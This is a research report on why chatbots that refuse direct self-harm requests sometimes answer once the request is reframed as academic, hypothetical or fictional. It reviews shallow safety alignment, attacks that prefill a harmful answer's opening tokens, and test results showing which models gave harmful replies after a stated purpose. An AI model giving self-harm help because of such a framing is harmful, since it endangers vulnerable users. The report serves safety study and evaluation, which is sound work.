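# What self-harm framing bypasses show about refusal training in language models

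## How refusal training works and what a framing bypass is

This report discusses suicide and self-harm. Anyone who needs support can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, contact Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or find a local service through the international directory Find a Helpline.

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use it for many subjects, including self-harm. It works fairly well on plain requests, but it has sometimes failed against framing bypasses, in which a chatbot that refused a direct question about self-harm answers it once the user calls the question academic, hypothetical or fictional.

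### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, the model takes in the whole conversation so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, and so on until the reply ends. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write π for the model, x for the input and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is then a product:

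π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The upright bar means "given". Every factor after the first includes the earlier part of the reply, so each new token depends on both the user's message and what the model has already written. A reply that opens with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal, because text that starts that way seldom ends in compliance, and similarly a reply that opens by agreeing will probably go on to comply.

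Earlier turns of a conversation have a similar effect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that a model treats the preceding dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it, which makes changing course harder.

### From base model to aligned model

Training first produces a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training in how to behave. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one family of open models. The base models first learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then from 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then from a further 50 or 100 billion that taught them to handle long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and the training that turned it into an assistant took about nine more.

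Those nine days were spent on supervised training with examples, preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse replies) and reinforcement learning. An aligned model is a base model that has had further training of this kind to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often the smaller Olmo 3 model gave unsafe answers after different stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe. In the version built for ordinary chat, the figure was 3.0% after the supervised stage, rose with preference tuning, and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came with the supervised examples. This is one small model, and the benchmark covers harm in general, not self-harm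 specifically. The base model's other 61% of answers were not necessarily refusals, because Latif and colleagues counted any answer without substantive harmful help as safe.

In the supervised stage, developers collect requests along with the replies they want, and adjust the model so that those replies become more probable. To teach refusal, they mix in harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises. For a single example of n tokens it is:

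loss = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Each token of the desired reply adds to the loss, and it adds more the less probability the model gives that token. With natural logarithms, a token given a 90% chance adds about 0.1, and one given a 1% chance adds about 4.6. The formula has no term for harm. The model learns to refuse by imitating refusals, and it seems to need few of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that when refusals make up roughly 5% of the training examples, a model often gives safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

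The training loss is summed over the whole reply, but there is reason to think that most of the learning happens at the start. Qi and colleagues point out that a base model has already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal once it has begun. If so, the later words of a refusal add little to the loss from the outset, and training has most to change in the opening. The training examples also rarely, if ever, include replies that begin by giving harmful help and then break off to refuse, because people do not naturally write them.

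In reinforcement learning, the model itself writes several replies to a request, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a case in which a small Qwen model wrote eight replies to each of a large set of harmful prompts, some plain and some adversarial. The developers threw out every prompt whose eight replies were all safe or all unsafe, because the model can learn only from a mixture.

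That filter matters for framing bypasses both when a model always refuses and when it always complies. If a model already opens every reply to a request with a refusal, it never reaches the harmful continuation, so training never penalises it for one. This is why Qi and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to act mainly on the opening as well. If a framing draws an unsafe answer eight times out of eight, this recipe drops that prompt too, so the model may learn nothing from the most effective framings. Latif and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they designed their own safety training. To get more safe replies to reward, they added a safety instruction to the prompts during training, then removed it for testing.

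The grader's criteria matter as much as how often a response meets them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's move away from training models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Under the earlier approach, a reasoning model in the supervised stage received each prompt with the written policy for that kind of content, and produced reasoning and an answer. The developers removed unsafe answers and trained on the rest, with the policy text deleted from the prompt, so that the model would learn to recall the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement stage, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

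With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to safe completion, which trains a model to give the safe part of an answer. The reward for a reply is now r = h × s, where h scores its helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.2 for helpfulness, for example, which gives a reward of 0.2. A reply that declines the dangerous part, explains why and offers something constructive might get 0.8. Training now grades what the reply contains rather than what the user seems to want. This matters for framing bypasses because a new stated purpose changes the apparent intent of a request but leaves the dangerous content of the answer unchanged.

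### What developers ask of a model

Self-harm is a difficult subject for a refusal policy because a bare refusal is also a failure. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models, a model must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should also acknowledge the user's feelings, convey that the user is not alone, point to people who can help, and urge immediate help if the danger is imminent. It should never change the subject or quit the conversation. Most of this was already in the February 2025 version. In October, OpenAI added that a model should respond the same way when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user has not stated any intention. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision in August 2026 and list no change to the self-harm rule.

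Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) give a clinical reason for chatbots to do more than refuse. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, they write that a chatbot that ends the conversation and displays a crisis number may not be giving adequate support, and that cutting off someone in crisis may itself do harm. Developers take different approaches. According to the primer, Google's Gemini redirects high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT combines empathy with referral. Saltz and Leibowicz also distinguish suicide from non-suicidal self-injury, which by definition involves no intent to die, though the two often occur in the same people.

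Developers also want models to allow legitimate uses. Anthropic sorts its test messages on this subject into three groups: clearly concerning, benign (such as questions about suicide prevention research), and ambiguous (such as fiction, research, or indirect expressions of distress). It checks longer conversations for over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, as well as for over-sharing. Research appears in both the benign and ambiguous groups, and the same stated purpose can indeed be an ordinary reason for asking or a cover for something else.

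### Three kinds of framing bypass

A framing bypass occurs when a model refuses a request, then answers the same request after the user attaches a different purpose to it. If a novelist asks how a grieving character might feel and gets an answer, that isn't a bypass, because no model had any reason to refuse. It also isn't a bypass if the model responds to a reframed request with general information about prevention, because it is still withholding what it withheld before.

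Some commercial chatbots use a filter in addition to refusal training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes classifiers that automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. In a product with such a filter, a bypass means that the training failed and then the filter did too.

The cases differ in what the user has revealed:

1. (Disclosed risk) The user states an intention to self-harm or die, and later gives the request another purpose.
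2. (Hinted risk) The user states no such intention, but something in the conversation points to danger.
3. (No sign of risk) The user shows no distress and gives a benign purpose from the start.

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested models with a simulated user who first disclosed an intention to harm themselves, later described the inquiry as academic, and never retracted the disclosure. Academic inquiry may deserve some latitude in general, but there is little doubt about the right response when the user has disclosed such an intention and not taken it back. Schoene and Canca argue that such a disclosure should trigger protections that are much harder to undo.

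Risk is harder for a model to handle when the user only hints at it. Clinicians listen for indirect signs, and Saltz and Leibowicz mention two from a leading theory of suicide: feeling like a burden and feeling that one doesn't belong anywhere. OpenAI's October 2025 rule covers hinted risk, but it helps only if the model recognizes the signs. Even then, the model could give more weight to the user's stated purpose.

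When a user shows no sign of risk, whether answering is a mistake depends on what the answer contains. Developers want the model to give an overview of prevention research, but not information that would help someone harm themselves, whoever asks. The definition of a framing bypass also requires a refusal, which in this case has to come from a separate conversation where a user made the request directly. Schoene and Canca concede that protections based on disclosure don't work when users disclose nothing, and that guardrails strict enough to cover this case would interfere with many legitimate uses. They also ask whether a general-purpose model can be safe for everyone.

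### Two senses of "shallow"

A common explanation for failures of this kind is that safety training is shallow. "Shallow" has at least two meanings here, which are easy to confuse.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training changes a base model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, which they call "shallow safety alignment". They support this by comparing base and aligned models token by token. A model with "deep" alignment, in their sense, can recover after its reply has started badly.

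The other is about cues in the request. A model may refuse because a request resembles the openly harmful ones in its training, and miss a request for the same thing in different words. Yuan and colleagues give an example from outside self-harm. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question in neutral wording, and flatly declined a second version that sought the same information but sounded more malicious. They call refusal training brittle for this reason. *ALTSTEER* (2026) applies the phrase "shallow and brittle" to refusal-centred safety in general, which could cover either meaning. (Latif and colleagues use "shallow" in yet another way, for safety that later training can remove. That is a separate worry, since nobody retrains the model in a framing bypass.)

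A model can have one of these properties without the other. It might be good at abandoning a harmful reply halfway through and still fail to recognise a reframed request as the old one. Another model might recognise every reframing but be unable to stop once its reply has begun with agreement. A framing bypass changes the request and leaves the reply's first words to the model. Narrow cues explain directly why this works, because the new purpose removes whatever was triggering the refusal. Short reach explains it only if the new purpose first makes a refusal opening less likely, since the lack of later checks matters only once the reply has begun without a refusal. The remedies also differ, with practice at recovering from a bad start addressing short reach and practice with more varied requests addressing narrow cues.

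### The inference from bypasses to general robustness

Framing bypasses invite an argument in three steps:

1. Framing bypasses occur in conversations about self-harm.
2. Shallow refusal training is the best explanation for them.
3. Developers therefore need general robustness work, meaning training that makes refusals hold up across harmful subjects of every kind.

The first step is an observation. The second requires a clear definition of "shallow" and a reason to reject a rival explanation, that the model's training never settled how much a stated purpose should count when the context is ambiguous. The third is a stronger claim than it may seem, because a problem with a general cause can have a local fix, and it is harder to show that general work is required than that it would help.

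Qi and colleagues come closest to taking the second and third steps. They trace many weaknesses of aligned models to a single cause, short reach, and conclude that future safety training should go deeper. But the weaknesses they examine come from forcing the first words of a reply, adding machine-optimised text to a request, changing the settings for picking tokens, and retraining the model. None of these simply changes the stated purpose of a request, so applying their conclusion to framing bypasses requires a separate argument.

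Schoene and Canca, who did study a plain change of purpose, lean toward the opposite remedy. They think their results imply a need for domain-specific safety mechanisms, or for limits on where general-purpose models are deployed. They can only guess at the cause because the models are proprietary. One guess is that the model loses track of the earlier disclosure, but they consider this unlikely because the rest of the conversation shows that it remembers. The other is that it gives the academic framing more weight than the disclosure. This second guess does not clearly match either sense of "shallow". Even a model that keeps track of both statements, and whose refusal training covers its whole reply, could weigh the statements wrongly.

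## What tests of self-harm conversations have found

Schoene and Canca first published their study in July 2025, and they knew of no earlier attempt to get past a chatbot's safeguards on a mental health subject. The study is small, and it is easy to read too much into its headline figures. Later tests are much larger and mostly find that newer models do better. But the effect of framing varies a lot between models, and some failures involve no framing.

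### Two scripts and six chatbots

Schoene and Canca tested the free and paid versions of ChatGPT (both running GPT-4o), Perplexity AI, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pi. They wrote one script of nine user messages about self-harm and another of eleven about suicide. Each script opened with a first-person request, which they treated as the disclosure of intent, and introduced the academic purpose later. They refined the wording by testing it on several models and adjusted some messages for particular chatbots. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses. It shows what a determined user could get, but gives little idea of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

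The paper's results table marks four of the six chatbots as failing on self-harm and two on suicide. The two that failed on suicide, Perplexity and the paid ChatGPT, also failed on self-harm, so four chatbots failed on at least one topic. The text gives the total as five, but the table is probably more reliable because it matches the paper's descriptions of the individual chatbots.

The failures were not equally serious. Perplexity and the paid ChatGPT gave detailed and even personalised information about suicide, and a practising doctor who reviewed it for the researchers confirmed that it could lead to lethal harm. Gemini discussed self-harm in more general terms, then refused to go further and warned of misuse. Claude counts as a failure in the table, but Schoene and Canca say it gave only high-level academic information. They concede that they had no rigorous framework or numerical threshold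 for deciding when a chatbot had failed. Whether Claude failed depends on whether general information is acceptable after a disclosure or the disclosure should have ended the discussion.

In the self-harm script, Perplexity started giving surface-level information before the user had mentioned any academic purpose, so this failure was not a framing bypass. The clearest bypass came from the paid version of ChatGPT, which refused a request partway through the suicide script but continued once the user repeated that the purpose was academic.

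That episode offers slight evidence about Schoene and Canca's two explanations, that a model stops taking the disclosure into account or that it gives the new purpose more weight. The refusal fits the second explanation slightly better, because a model that no longer detected any danger would not be expected to refuse at that point. It doesn't rule out the first, because the model may have been reacting to the request alone.

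The gap between the two versions of ChatGPT is harder to explain. The free version refused throughout both scripts and offered sources of help, while the paid version failed both. Free accounts had a usage limit, and when the researchers reached it the conversation continued on ChatGPT's standard model, so GPT-4o may not have generated all of the free version's replies. The two versions may also have had different filters. The difference could also be due to chance, because the software picks each token partly at random and the paper gives only one outcome per chatbot and script. Whatever the reason, a failure in one version of a product can't safely be treated as a direct measurement of the underlying model's refusal training.

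### Answers without any reframing

Chatbots don't always refuse in the first place. In a study led by RAND, a US research institute, and published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025, researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*, the questions covered statistics and policy, advice for people in distress, and the process of suicide attempts. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk that a direct answer to each question could help someone to self-harm, and the researchers used the average ratings to sort the questions into five levels, from very low to very high risk.

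ChatGPT answered the high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*, and Claude also answered some directly. Each question was asked on its own, without a scripted lead-up or a change of stated purpose. Most were worded neutrally and factually, which may have had much the same effect as an academic framing. Alternatively, the developers may have considered this kind of information acceptable. In that case, refusal training worked as they intended, and the clinicians disagreed with the policy.

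In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked newer models the same 30 questions, 100 times each, through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs) rather than consumer apps. Their main subject is Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors.

On the high-risk questions, GPT-5 gave direct answers 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. Kimi K2 did so 2% of the time, and DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Ash never did. On the very-high-risk questions, every model gave close to zero direct answers, except that GPT-5.1 answered one question directly 81% of the time. All of these models can evidently hold back on the most dangerous questions, but they start doing so at different levels of risk. Differences this large on identical questions look more like the result of each developer's choices than of a limit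 that all refusal training shares.

On questions that clinicians rated very low in risk, such as those about national statistics and policy, all three GPT-5 models answered directly every time, while Gemini did so 53% of the time, DeepSeek 36% and Ash 5%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance, and that directness alone doesn't measure safety.

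### Repeating the tests on newer models

Plainly unsafe requests no longer reveal differences between these models. Stamatis and colleagues ran an older benchmark of such requests, and every model responded safely in nearly 100% of cases. When they ran Schoene and Canca's two scripts 100 times each, between 98.9% and 100% of replies from GPT-4o, three GPT-5 models and Ash were safe.

Those percentages count replies, but one bad reply is enough to make a conversation unsafe. The lowest score, GPT-5.2's on the suicide script, comes from 12 unsafe replies out of 1,100, or 1.1%. Each of the 100 conversations had 11 replies, so the unsafe ones could have come from as few as two conversations or as many as 12. If they came from 12, the failure rate would be 12% of conversations, which is much less reassuring.

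GPT-4o was safe in 99.4% of its replies to the self-harm script and nearly all of its replies to the suicide script, yet the paid version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, had failed both in 2025. Better models can't fully explain the difference, because both tests used a model with the same name. OpenAI may have updated it, or the app may have behaved differently from the API. The standard of failure also differed. Stamatis and colleagues used GPT-4o as the automated judge, so it was scoring its own replies. It judged whether each reply gave enough information to answer the user's original question, and general information of the kind Claude gave would probably have passed. Schoene and Canca had also told OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic about their results in advance, so developers have had time to train against these particular scripts.

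A third test in *Beyond Simulations* comes closer to isolating the effect of framing. It used questions that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, had written to test OpenAI's safe completion method. Stamatis and colleagues put each question to a model, recorded the reply, then added a brief benign purpose and recorded the next reply. Ten of the questions concerned self-harm and suicide, and each model received each of these 100 times. The automated judge labelled a reply harmful if it contained information or encouragement that could enable the behaviour, or presented the behaviour as positive or normal.

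| Model | Harmful replies before the purpose | Harmful replies after the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Mentioning a purpose in a few words more than quadrupled Kimi K2's rate of harmful replies and more than doubled DeepSeek's, but the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini barely changed and GPT-5.2's fell. Ash had by far the lowest rate without a stated purpose, and it rose 25-fold with one. Most of GPT-5.1's rate was already there when no purpose was mentioned. Susceptibility to framing therefore seems to vary widely between models, and a model that does well on direct questions may still be susceptible. However, these are net changes and don't give the number of framing bypasses, because cases where a model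 refused first and complied second are offset by cases of the reverse. The tests also used only ten questions, which is a narrow base even when each is repeated many times.

With the benign purpose added, GPT-5 and Gemini gave harmful replies at about the same rate on self-harm but more often on related subjects. On eating disorders, GPT-5's rate rose from 18% to 34% and Gemini's from 40% to 54%. On substance abuse, GPT-5's rose from 31% to 45% and Gemini's from 20% to 36%. The developers may have worked on self-harm in particular, and the benefit may not have fully carried over to the other subjects. But the questions differed between subjects, and some may have been easier to reframe.

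The judge also recorded whether a reply offered to produce more material, such as further examples or a longer version. On the self-harm questions, Gemini did this in 0.6% of its first replies and 57% of its second ones, although its rate of harmful replies hardly changed. The rate of such offers rose from 20% to 88% for GPT-5 and from 8% to 92% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 was again an exception, falling from 90% to 23%. Such an offer can be harmless, but a large jump after a single line suggests that many models had stopped treating the exchange as a possible crisis and started treating it as a task.

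### Fiction, farewell notes and indirect signs

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, found a similar tendency in a much larger evaluation published in August 2026. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 artificial users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Eight developers had released the models between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

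Transluce had help from some of the companies whose models it tested. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic, and both companies and Google DeepMind gave it special access to compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce published its transcripts, the judges' scores and a template of the agreements it signed, so outsiders can check much of the work. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the rates are a better guide to how models compare than to how often real conversations go wrong.

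The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They also did more to connect users with human support than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did. Transluce could only test those older models through their APIs, so the models may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time.

Most of the newer models' failures came when they treated the user's situation as a practical task. Transluce found that they would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story might be about the user, which it calls a gray area. Its published summary also mentions help with farewell notes, but as one of the "few remaining instances" of practical help in preparing for death. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* makes the stronger claim that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction, farewell notes and similar tasks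 even when the user's distress should have been apparent. The two accounts agree about fiction. It is safer to rely on Transluce's own wording about farewell notes, which does not suggest that newer models routinely help with them.

Fiction of this kind poses a different problem from Schoene and Canca's scripts, in which the user claimed an academic purpose to get information that the model should have withheld. A story or a farewell note may contain no dangerous information. If it does harm, it does so because of who is asking and what the writing means to that person, so a model that checks only for dangerous content would miss it. It may not be a framing bypass either, since the model may never have refused a direct version of the request. In most of these cases, the user only hints at risk. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't great at detecting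 such hints and will still help with the task.

Axios reports that models increasingly include supportive and harmful content in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and also write the requested story. This is some improvement, since older models were more likely to give the harmful content without expressing concern. But a test that only checks for a helpline number will pass replies that it should fail.

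Transluce found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. For recent models, API results like those in the earlier study by Stamatis and colleagues are therefore probably a fair guide to what a chatbot's replies would contain. This doesn't settle what happened with GPT-4o in 2025, because Transluce could no longer test it in the app.

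The company mpathic's benchmark, mPACT, relies more directly on clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) explains that licensed clinicians write scenarios containing both explicit and subtle signs of risk, and trained psychologists then hold extended conversations with the chatbots. Mpathic scores how well a model detects and interprets the signs, and how good its response is. In the May 2026 results, models struggled with the subtle signs, which agrees with Transluce's findings on fiction. Mpathic designed and scored the benchmark, and it stands to gain if developers conclude that they need this kind of testing, so the agreement with a nonprofit's separate evaluation is stronger evidence than mpathic's result alone. Psychologists can improvise in ways that a fixed script can't, though they can hold far fewer conversations than a simulator.

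Some recent results are discouraging even when distress is obvious. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, described research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. In November 2026, the group that wrote the before-and-after questions published a test of ChatGPT with simulated children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that 41% of ChatGPT's replies were harmful, and 82% when testers used simple bypass techniques.

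If those figures are right, a simple bypass still doubles the rate of harmful replies in a leading product. But the figures also cover topics other than self-harm, such as disordered eating, and they come from a campaigning organisation that says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Transluce's finding that newer models almost never facilitate suicide is about a narrower and more extreme behaviour, so both results can be true.

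### Real conversations

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot can fail, but not whether people in distress present their requests as research or fiction. The parents who brought *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025 allege that ChatGPT gave their teenage son information about suicide after he presented his requests as fiction. OpenAI's court response denied that it caused his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards.

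The other half of *Beyond Simulations* is the largest study of ordinary use. Stamatis and colleagues drew 20,000 conversations at random from Ash users who had agreed to share their data, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot should recognise risk and point to crisis resources, and a separate classifier model scans the user's messages for signs of risk and can show a banner with the same kind of information. The researchers looked for conversations in which both layers failed.

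An automated judge read each conversation four times. In the September batch it flagged 576 conversations at least once, and the safety classifier had already caught 300 of them. Psychologists reviewed the other 276 and found a risk of suicide or self-injury in 45. Ash had given crisis resources in 42 of those 45. The other three involved self-injury but not suicide. For December the researchers sent a conversation to the psychologists only if the judge had flagged it at least three times, because the looser rule had produced more false alarms than they could handle. This left 68 conversations to review. The psychologists found risk in 35, and Ash had given crisis resources in all of them.

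Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The rate depends heavily on which conversations are counted, because many flagged conversations involved no risk. Ash failed in three, or about 4%, of the 80 conversations in which the psychologists confirmed a risk that the classifier had missed. Those three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations.

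Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations to check for cases the judge had missed, without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six involved risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. From this the researchers calculate that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. That is a useful limit on the overall failure rate, but six cases are too few to show how reliable Ash is once someone is at risk. Its true success rate in those conversations could be as low as 54%, based on a 95% confidence interval using the same method as the researchers' interval for their judge.

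These rates are far lower than those in the tests, where Ash gave harmful replies to 10% of the self-harm questions that followed a stated benign purpose. But the audit counted conversations in which a user at risk received no crisis resources, not harmful replies. A reply with both a helpline number and harmful information would have counted as a success, and Axios describes this combination as increasingly common in general chatbots. The psychologists also didn't sort conversations by whether the user had given an academic or fictional purpose, so the audit provides no rate for framing bypasses. Most conversations in the sample involved no risk, which keeps any rate per conversation low.

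The audit does capture how people actually talk. One user had made up a private code of shapes and colours to describe thoughts of self-harm and how strong they were, which few test designers would have thought of. The safety classifier missed the later messages, which used only the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. This suggests that a model can sometimes detect hinted risk when it has the earlier conversation as context.

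Employees of Slingshot, which makes Ash, ran most of the study. Ash may also be a poor stand-in for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Slingshot trained it on psychotherapy data and then on expert-annotated examples, and detecting suicide and self-injury risk was an explicit aim. People open Ash for emotional support, so it can treat almost any mention of suicide as personal and decline a question about national statistics with little downside. A general-purpose chatbot has to answer that question for a student or a journalist, and help a novelist with a difficult chapter. These legitimate uses make an academic or fictional framing plausible, and Ash has much less need to allow for them.

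## The view that refusal depends on the first words of the reply

Tests on chatbots measure how often they fail, but don't explain how a new stated purpose causes them to fail. One explanation is that the first few words of a reply largely determine whether the rest is a refusal, because each token depends on the ones before it. If so, a framing bypass only needs to change how the reply begins.

Qi and colleagues named this idea shallow safety alignment and provided its best-known evidence. They credit earlier researchers with finding that the differences between a base model and its aligned version fade as a reply gets longer. Qi and colleagues then argued that most of a model's safety comes from the differences at the start of the reply.

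### Starting a refusal and continuing one

Qi and colleagues studied two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each in a base and an aligned version. They used 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of misuse. The aligned models refused nearly all of them. Llama began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase.

To test whether these phrases are more than a habit of style, Qi and colleagues took base models, which have had no refusal training, and had them continue from the first few words of a refusal. Without this opening, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the most effective of the five openings they tried, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The aligned versions, with no opening supplied, had rates of 0% and 2.1%. On this measure, a few supplied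 words made the base models about as safe as the versions trained to refuse.

Those are the best results of the five, and the other openings left between 2.7% and 16.4% of replies harmful. The measure was also fairly lenient. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. A useless, off-topic reply from a base model would therefore have counted as harmless too. Still, even the worst Gemma result, a fall from 85.4% to 14.1%, is a large effect for so few words.

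The experiment suggests that refusing consists of two abilities, starting a refusal and continuing one, and that a base model already has the second. Refusal training could therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal opening very likely after a harmful request while leaving the model's later behaviour unchanged. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case in which training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero. The whole answer then has zero probability, even if the model would be certain to write the rest after that token.

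### Where training changed the model

That a shortcut exists doesn't mean that training took it. To check, Qi and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions at each position in a reply, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For position k it is:

D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [π_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / π_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

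Here x is the request, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the reply so far, and v runs over every token that could come next. For each possible next token, the formula takes the logarithm of the aligned model's probability divided by the base model's, and multiplies it by the aligned model's probability. The sum over all tokens is zero if both models give every token the same probability.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that only two tokens are possible at each position. At the start of a reply, the aligned model gives 98% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 2% to one that begins an answer, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 2.2. Later in the reply, the aligned model splits 55% to 45% between two tokens and the base model splits evenly, so the divergence is 0.005.

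The result depends heavily on the choice of reply text. Qi and colleagues gave both models harmful answers generated by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. At the tenth token, for example, the comparison is between the two models' predictions after nine tokens of a harmful answer. Averaged over the examples, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. At the start, the aligned model is very likely to refuse and the base model isn't. After several words of a harmful answer, the two would continue in much the same way.

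The models' behaviour agreed with this. When Qi and colleagues supplied the aligned Llama model with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases. With ten tokens the figure was 51.5%, and with forty it was 57.0%. Most of the loss came within the first five tokens, which is what one would expect if the model's safety lay mainly in its opening. (Someone typing into an ordinary chatbot app can't do this, because the app lets users write only their own side of the conversation.)

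Some evidence comes from newer models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found that the KL divergence between the base and aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on. Supplying four tokens was enough to produce harmful replies 47.5% of the time. The two versions still diverge later in the reply, but some of that divergence probably has little to do with safety, because KL divergence reflects changes in writing style as well as in willingness to help with something dangerous. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the aligned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

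In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety alignment of current models as shallow, though it cited Qi and colleagues for this. Shallow alignment is avoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a training method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, that keeps the divergence from the base model high throughout replies to harmful requests and low on ordinary ones. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't release the base models it requires.

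### Why training would concentrate on the opening

Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training mainly affects the first words of a reply because neither human-written examples nor reinforcement learning gives a model much practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful reply. Later researchers have tried to derive this concentration from the training gradient, which is the direction and size of the adjustment that each example makes to the model.

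In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a base model can already continue a refusal. In supervised training, the push towards a desired token is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it, so a token at 1% gets a push of 0.99 and a token at 95% gets 0.05. If a base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability and the rest a high one, nearly all of the push goes to the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both supervised training and a common form of preference tuning. They also show that the imbalance persists as training continues if the training steps are small enough.

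Their proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain. When they measured this on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the base models' probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around one half. Lyu and colleagues call this a softer version of their assumption, and point out that one half is high for ordinary language, where many different words could come next. That is fair, but a token at 50% still gets about half of the maximum push from training. So the argument explains a stronger effect on the opening better than it explains the absence of any effect after it. The probability also rose within harmful answers, which helps to explain why supplying the first few words of one has such a large effect.

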